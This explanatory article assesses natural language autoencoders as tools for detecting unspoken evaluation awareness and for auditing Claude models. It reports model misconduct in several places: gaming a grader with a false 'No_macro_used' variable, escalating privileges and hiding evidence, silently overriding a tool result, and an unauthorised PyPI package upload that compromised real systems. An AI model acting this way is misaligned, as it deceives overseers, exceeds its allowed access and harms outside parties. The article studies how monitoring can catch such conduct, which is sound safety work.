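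The researchers treat the 4% rate on coding sessions as an approximate noise floor. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation isn't clearly different from the rate on real coding work. Anthropic reports much higher rates on some evaluations. The measure flagged 26% of problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 16% of transcripts in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding.

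The researchers steered Opus 4.6 by adding vectors for being tested, made from paired prompts as described earlier, at every layer. They scaled the vectors to a tenth of the typical length of an activation in the middle of the model. On all six evaluations, steering towards awareness raised the measured rate of awareness and steering away lowered it. This held even for MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of exam-style questions on which the model never mentioned a test. The researchers also checked older transcripts from the Opus 4.6 audit, in which the model was steered away from awareness on nine alignment evaluations. Six had almost no awareness, spoken or unspoken, to begin with. On the other three, both kinds declined steadily as the steering got stronger.

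This result is weaker than it looks because some of the rise could come from the verbalizer reading the added vector directly, whether or not the model became more suspicious. The vector came from a prompt about testing, and the researchers added it at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. Bazzani and Mossing found that a verbalizer can describe a concept that someone has added to an activation. A better test would be to add the vector only at early tokens and then describe later ones, where nothing had been added.

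**Realism.** The researchers had Claude rewrite the user prompts in eleven evaluations to be more like real requests. One GPQA question begins "You have prepared an unknown organic compound" and ends with four lettered options. In the rewritten version, someone says hello, explains they have just made a compound in the lab, and asks which of four candidates fits the data. The measured rate of evaluation awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations. Several differences were within noise, and some evaluations had so little measured awareness to begin with that it could hardly fall.

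### Statements that the measure missed

On the blackmail evaluation, the measure detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this partly to sampling, since a response runs to several thousand tokens and a remark about being tested takes up only a small part of it.

If a fraction q of a response's tokens would each produce a description that indicates evaluation awareness, the chance that 50 randomly chosen tokens include at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰.

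| Share of tokens with an aware description | Chance of flagging the transcript |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 10% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 2% | 64% |
| 5% | 92% |

Describing more tokens would solve this problem but would take more compute. Averaging activations over windows of tokens, as in Bazzani and Mossing's multiscale NLA, might cover a long response with fewer descriptions, if the awareness lasts for more than a few tokens.

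The other, more worrying part of the explanation is that the descriptions didn't express awareness even at tokens right next to an explicit statement about a test. These tokens are the closest the study has to a known answer, because the model had just written, or was about to write, that it might be in a test. More sampling wouldn't help if the description omits the suspicion where it should be easiest to find. The activation at that layer may not have contained the suspicion, or the verbalizer may have left it out. The researchers leave the question to future work.

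An overseer should therefore give a missing signal much less weight than a positive one. Suppose a model recognises half of its tests, and the measure flags 30% of the transcripts where it does (an invented figure) and 4% of the others. A flag would raise the chance that the model was aware from 50% to 88%, but the absence of a flag would lower it only to 42%. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator who has read that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts may treat the absence of a description as clearing the model.

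Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness, but they recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. They call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary, and a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

Even some of those comparisons need care, because the table implies that the rate depends on response length. If 20 tokens in a response would produce aware descriptions, the measure would flag a 1,000-token response about 64% of the time and a 10,000-token response about 10% of the time. A difference in rate between two evaluations could therefore come entirely from response length. Comparing the same evaluation before and after a change is safer, as long as the change doesn't alter response length much.

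### A belief, or a response to format?

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model differs between tests and real use, but they do not accept that the manipulations show that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented only how artificial a prompt looks, or whether the prompt is laid out like a benchmark, would change in the same way.

For example, the realism edits made the chemistry question more believable as a real request, but they also removed its exam phrasing and lettered options. We should therefore expect a lower rate whether the state is a suspicion of testing or a response to exam format.

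Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detect evaluation or just prompt format. She trained a probe in the usual way, with benchmark questions as examples of evaluation and real chat requests as examples of deployment. She had a model rewrite real requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluations. But it classified none of a set of conversational evaluation prompts as evaluations. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

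A second probe, trained on all four combinations of purpose and format, made the first mistake only 7.2% of the time and recognised every conversational evaluation prompt. So a probe can learn something other than layout, but what it learns may not be awareness. All the conversational evaluation prompts came from one dataset, and the probe could have learned what that dataset's sentences look like.

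NLA training doesn't use labelled tests, so an NLA can't learn a shortcut in quite this way. It could still describe an exam-like layout as an "evaluation context", particularly if its warm-start summaries did. Researchers could check this by running real requests in benchmark format, the combination missing from Devbunova's study, through the Opus 4.6 NLA. If the measured rate of awareness were as high as on real benchmarks, format would explain most of the benchmark rate. For the alignment evaluations, the comparison with flagged traffic is a partial version of this test, because real jailbreak attempts can look a lot like staged ones. Measured awareness was low in the flagged traffic, which makes it less likely that the measure responds to harmful subject matter alone.

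For the capability benchmarks, the descriptions may be about where a problem comes from, which is simpler than either suspicion or layout. Some name the benchmark, as in "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise a problem's source without representing that anyone is testing it now, much as a student recognises an old exam question in a textbook.

If a model responds only to format, developers can fix a test by making its prompts look natural. But if the model infers from many clues that it is being tested, removing one may do little. One such clue is how convenient it is that Kyle's affair turns up in the same inbox as the news of the model's deprecation.

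### Asking the model instead

Asking the target model a follow-up question, such as "Is the preceding transcript from an evaluation?", takes far less compute than an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the answer might also track the model's belief, but give two reasons to prefer NLA descriptions. First, the model can reread the whole transcript when it answers and connect clues that it hadn't connected while responding. The verbalizer receives only a single activation, so it has less to draw new inferences from. Second, the model might lie. The verbalizer's training rewards it for including what is in the activation, so it may report a suspicion that the target model would conceal.

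The researchers present the first reason as speculation, and it is a matter of degree. One activation can hold a lot of information about a prompt, as the tests with known answers showed, and a capable verbalizer could infer from "AI assistant, blackmail, shutdown" that the scenario is a safety test. Šekrst and Geld object to the second reason. They argue that a complete encoding would identify the state without showing what it does, and that honesty doesn't guarantee accuracy. They cite psychological research in which people sincerely gave wrong reasons for their judgments.

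AISI found that Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked and mentioned them 2.3% of the time unprompted. The difference could mean that the model suspected a test without saying so, or that it worked out the answer only once asked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) analyses models' ability to distinguish tests from deployment separately from their propensity to do so. A follow-up question mainly measures ability, but a safety test is distorted only if the model uses that ability while responding.

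### Probes and other tools on the same problem

Here the auditor already knows what to look for, which should favour a probe. The auditor could also run a probe on every token, which would remove the sampling problem.

Heidari and colleagues tested a probe on six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built it from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probe separated evaluation prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. But the prompt-by-prompt correlation between its score and what the models wrote never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than with a random direction. Steering towards the evaluation end of the probe's direction made three of the models mention tests more.

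The correlation could be weak because models often recognise tests without saying so, or because the probe measures something else. It would probably be weak anyway, because at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. The study has no label for each prompt, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to supply such a label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that print the sign "§" whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on edited transcripts so that it would stop discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning but still print the sign in its answer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers. This rose to 94.3% when the system prompt described the interaction as an evaluation, and fell to zero when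 the prompt said it wasn't one.

The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations before it. They built every tool from the original Qwen, so that none could have learned what the sign meant. The table gives AUCs for the best version of each tool at the position that worked best, which was just before the model starts reasoning.

| Benchmark | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
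|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No tool was reliable across all four, and these figures probably overstate how well the tools work, because the researchers picked the best of ten probes, 22 ways of reading the lens and 18 ways of reading the oracle. The scores on BBH mean little, since every prompt there opens with one of two words, and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. A probe built from 16 contrasting pairs, like the one Heidari and colleagues used, had a median of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Steering with its direction still raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%. A direction can evidently change a behaviour without being useful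 for detecting it, which is another reason to be cautious about the steering results for the NLA.

The sign is an imperfect label. It tracks the original model's remarks that something looks like a test question, but not its remarks about the intent behind a request, which are closer to what an auditor worries about in the blackmail scenario. In two tests of tool-using agents, the sign appeared in at most 6.3% of answers even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. The tools may also fail in some cases because the model recognises a test only partway through its reasoning.

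Donnelly and colleagues didn't test an NLA, but their organism would make such a test possible. Researchers could train an NLA on the original Qwen3.5-27B, apply the 50-token measure to the organism's responses before the sign appears, and count how often the measure and the sign agree. This would show how often the measure misses or gives false alarms on individual prompts, which isn't known for Opus 4.6. It would also help with the objection about format, because the system prompt can switch the sign on or off while the question stays the same.

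## Audits of production models

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, its researchers investigate transcripts in which the model did something strange or worrying. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they usually start with only vague ideas about the cause, so a tool they can use without first choosing a question suits them. They read descriptions of the model's activations from across the transcript, form a more specific hypothesis, and look for other evidence. The published cases come from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. The true cause isn't known in these cases, so the strength of each one depends mostly on the other evidence.

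### Replies in a language the user hadn't used

Early training checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one conversation about suicide and self-harm, the user wrote only in English but mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" did not seem to trigger the switch, because the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". Descriptions of the activations at tokens before "vodka" already mentioned Russian, and they suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in a second language.

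They then counted language names in the descriptions from five transcripts where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each transcript, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model wrote anything in it. The descriptions rarely mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer wasn't naming languages at random.

The signal appeared early and on very little evidence, which made the researchers suspect a fault in the fine-tuning data. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left the response in Russian, a model trained on the pair would learn to look for signs of a user's "real" language in English text. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data.

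This is the best supported of the production cases, because the hypothesis was specific and the researchers could check it against the data. But finding faulty pairs doesn't prove that they caused the behaviour. Fine-tuning datasets are large, so a search for one kind of mistake may turn up examples whether or not they affect the model's behaviour. Training a model without the faulty pairs would be a better test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the data corroborated their hypothesis, while Anthropic's introduction for general readers says that the data caused the behaviour.

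It is also less clear that the model had a belief about the user. Training on faulty pairs might have linked some feature of translated English directly to a Russian reply, without the model representing anything about the user. The descriptions would probably mention Russian in either case, so counting language names can't show which explanation is right. One could ask the model which public holidays the user probably celebrates. A belief that the user is Russian should affect the answer, but a tendency to reply in Russian might not. Descriptions of similar prompts that the model answered in English would also help. If those mentioned Russian just as often, the mentions wouldn't explain the switch.

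The NLA may not have been necessary here. Karvonen and colleagues found that older Claude models could usually guess the explanation from an account of the behaviour alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, find it hard to imagine what question to a supervised tool, such as an activation oracle, would have led them to the same observation. Both points could be right. Someone could have listed faulty data among several possible causes, and the early mentions of Russian could still have given a reason to search for it.

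### A tool result that the model didn't report

Automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. In one example, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its system prompt had told it that the user couldn't see tool outputs, for security reasons, but also that it should report results accurately.

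The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and then used that answer instead of the tool's. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE latent contributed to a particular output. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original problem. The model's final answer drew on both its earlier answer and the tool result, but more strongly on the earlier answer.

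The two methods give consistent accounts of the arithmetic. The graph also estimates which earlier positions the model drew on, and a description of a single activation can't provide that. Suppressing the latent for 91 and checking whether the model then reported 492 would be stronger evidence.

The graph doesn't show whether the model meant to deceive the user, which is the more serious question. The descriptions referred to deception and to something being incorrect at the token where Opus 4.6 gave its answer, but not at the tokens before it. The researchers therefore think the model registered the discrepancy as it answered, rather than planning to deceive.

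That is plausible, but it relies on what the earlier descriptions left out. On the blackmail evaluation, descriptions didn't mention a suspicion that the model was expressing in writing at the next token, so they could also miss a plan. The evidence of deception is also weak, because the descriptions referred to it at only one token. The activation might have contained only two conflicting numbers, and the verbalizer might have added the idea of deception. The researchers could rerun the example with a system prompt saying that the user can see the tool's output. If Opus 4.6 was relying on the user not seeing the conflict, it should then mention the conflict more often.

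### A wrong answer repeated

Opus 4.6 also had a fault that the researchers call "answer thrashing". On one maths problem, its working kept reaching the correct answer, 24, but it kept answering 48, and its writing sounded more and more frustrated. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers, and they used an NLA to investigate. They count answer thrashing among the behaviours that the NLA's descriptions helped them trace to training data.

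Here the hypothesis came before the descriptions, so the NLA did not suggest a new cause. Having a hypothesis already also makes it easier to find support in the descriptions, because they contain many stray claims. A mention of 48 would mean little by itself, since the model kept writing that number. Descriptions from before 48 first appeared would be more informative. If they already identified 48 as the answer while the working pointed to 24, that would fit memorisation much better than a slip that the model then repeated.

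### Motives in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8

The cases from later models are about motives, which are harder to check. In one training task, Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It wrote a script that used them anyway and set a variable at the top, "No_macro_used", to true. Its output did not explain the variable. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions of its activations contained explicit reasoning about a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead the grader.

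Bazzani and Mossing summarise a second case from an early version of the same model. The model devised an exploit that gave it more privileges on a computer system than it was supposed to have, then removed the evidence. According to the descriptions of its activations, it removed the evidence to avoid detection and deliberately made parts of the exploit look innocent.

The worst behaviour in both cases, the false variable and the missing evidence, is visible in the transcript. The descriptions add a motive, but a human reader would probably guess the same one from these facts, and the verbalizer could too.

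A description tells us more when it rules out an innocent explanation. The false variable came at the top of the script, so the model might have written it while intending to comply and then used a macro later. If the descriptions at the variable already treat it as a trick, and if they are right, the model was planning to break the rule before it did so, which nobody could learn from the script. Coding agents also often delete temporary files, so removing traces of work isn't always concealment. Researchers could collect descriptions from many ordinary clean-ups, and if those also mentioned avoiding detection, the phrase would be poor evidence of a motive to conceal.

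The follow-up experiment on rewards for even numbers supports the idea that descriptions can pick up unspoken information about grading. But it used a different model and a prompt that stated the reward, so it can't confirm what Mythos Preview was doing when it wrote the variable.

Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Opus 4.8, researchers used NLA descriptions to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. An overseer reading the transcripts would have had no reason to single out these cases. NLAs have the clearest advantage in this kind of use, but it is also where a mistake would be hardest to notice.

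It would be unsurprising for a model to represent a grader, because much of its training consists of graded tasks. But the verbalizer may also associate such tasks with graders, so it could mention one when the activation contains only the type of task. Researchers could check by editing the descriptions so that the supposed grader rewards something else, such as shorter code, and steering the model with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions. If the model's work changed accordingly, this would at least show that information about a grader can affect its behavior on that task.

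### Success stories without a failure rate

In the language case, descriptions led researchers to a true and useful hypothesis. The published cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the researchers chose them after learning how the investigations turned out.

Suppose auditors use an NLA on 40 puzzling transcripts. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Weak tool | Strong tool |
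|---|---|---|
| Descriptions suggest the right cause | 6 | 30 |
| Descriptions suggest a wrong cause | 10 | 5 |
| Descriptions suggest nothing useful | 24 | 5 |
| Chance that a suggested cause is right | 38% | 86% |
| Successful cases published | 3 | 3 |

Readers would see three successes whether the tool works often or rarely. An auditor deciding whether to spend a week searching training data needs to know how often it works, and the published cases don't show that. The audit of the Haiku model organism did give a success rate, but only for a single planted flaw.

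Anthropic could estimate these rates from its regular audits. Auditors would write down each hypothesis from a description before checking it, and later record whether it was right, wrong or never resolved. They would also need to include some unremarkable transcripts to measure how often descriptions make ordinary behaviour look suspicious. Someone who hadn't read the descriptions should decide whether each hypothesis was right, since a person who already believes a hypothesis about deception may accept weak evidence for it.

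Outsiders can't rerun the cases from Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, so much of the criticism described earlier comes from tests on open models. Bazzani and Mossing say NLAs are commonly used in audits before release. Their examples come from Anthropic, where Mossing works and helped develop the method.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. How bad their behaviour was therefore depends partly on whether they recognised that the systems were real, which is the kind of question an NLA is supposed to help answer.

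Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

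An NLA would have needed far too much compute for the first pass. Describing 50 tokens in a transcript, as in the measure of evaluation awareness, takes about 25,000 tokens of output, so all 481 million transcripts would have needed about 12 trillion. The flagged transcripts alone would have needed about 230 billion. The compute would have been manageable for the few runs that contained the incidents, so an NLA would fit best at the end of such a search.

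To find out why the models acted as they did, Anthropic read their written reasoning, questioned them, and reran parts of the incidents in a simulated environment, sometimes with changes to the transcript (SC Media, *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*). The main findings in SC Media's account come from text and behaviour, and none of them depends on an NLA. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the assessment as an example of the investigations Anthropic's interpretability team has invested heavily in, so methods that read activations may have played some part, but that isn't enough to credit NLAs with any of the results.

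The findings about Claude Mythos 5 show what an NLA might have added. This model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In the reruns, Mythos 5 judged its tool outputs to be from real systems 1% of the time, called them simulated 72% of the time, and didn't consider the question the other 27%. But when Anthropic showed the same outputs by themselves to separate instances of Mythos 5, those instances judged 79% to be real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model explained away evidence that conflicted with what it was trying to do.

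Another possibility is that Mythos 5 represented the systems as real but wrote that they were simulated. Descriptions of its activations could in principle help to tell these explanations apart. But if a verbalizer recovered the tool outputs from an activation, it might judge that they looked real, just as the separate instances did. A description mentioning a live server would then reflect the verbalizer's judgement, not what Mythos 5 had concluded during the incident.

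The reruns provide better evidence about what affected the model's actions. With the original transcript, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm to real systems in 10% of runs. Stronger hints that the systems were real raised this only to 17%. But when Anthropic told it directly that its actions affected the real internet, it never carried out the PyPI attack. The model's view of its situation therefore seems to have mattered. However, the statement might also have worked as an implied instruction to stop, in which case we would learn little from the result about what the model had believed before.

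Anthropic also searched its reinforcement learning environments for the origin of the biased reasoning but found no definite cause. In the language case, the descriptions suggested a specific mistake that researchers could look for, but here the fault may be spread over many tasks. A description that mentioned rationalisation would restate the problem without indicating where in the training data to look.

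Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The first agreement runs for eight weeks. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR could use this access to check claims about what the models did and wrote. To check a claim based on an activation, it would also need to run experiments on the models or have Anthropic run them.

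### Monitoring at the end of 2026

In an update published on 3 December, Lindsey describes a change in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. For years the team mainly tried to break models down into understandable parts and work out how those parts interact. It now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

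One reason to monitor activations is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and he points to OpenAI's similar concerns about GPT-6 Astra. He concludes that methods for monitoring activations have become more urgent.

An NLA could contribute to such monitoring, but it probably takes too much compute to serve as the first check. One sensible arrangement would be for probes, which take much less compute, to select unusual moments for an NLA to describe. The descriptions could reveal problems that the probes weren't designed to detect, but only if a probe responded to something nearby, because the NLA would not be run otherwise.

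It's also unclear whether NLAs can recover the reasoning that Mythos 5.2 no longer writes down. Hu and Greenblatt seldom found the steps of a mathematical solution in descriptions, but the open models they tested may have done little hidden reasoning, so an NLA for Mythos 5.2 might recover more. Researchers could again use mathematics to test this, because they can change a number in a problem and predict how each intermediate result should change. If the descriptions changed as predicted, an auditor would have more reason to trust them on questions without a known answer.

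Checks for unspoken evaluation awareness seem more practical in the short term, since they need only a sample of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planned to include these checks in future pre-release audits.

### "Thoughts" in public, themes in practice

Anthropic's post introducing the method to the public, "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", says that activations encode Claude's thoughts and that the method, unlike earlier ones, speaks for itself. It adds that NLAs "revealed" that Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection after cheating on a training task. The Decoder used similar language, describing an NLA as a translation of activations into plain English and saying that models secretly think about the evaluator.

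The paper gives more cautious advice, which is to read descriptions for their themes and confirm them by other methods. Anthropic's public post gives much the same advice further down. It warns that descriptions can be wrong about a model's reasoning as well as about the text, and that mistakes about reasoning are harder to catch. But the paper isn't consistently cautious, since its abstract refers to cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated.

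The word "translation" is misleading because other people can read a translator's source text and compare it with the translation, but nobody can read activations that way. The best-known example from the blackmail evaluation is misleading for the same reason. "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" reads like Claude's own thought, but the verbalizer wrote it, in the first person, from a list of numbers. A reader following the paper's advice would note that several descriptions of this transcript suggest an artificial scenario, and would not treat the wording as Claude's.
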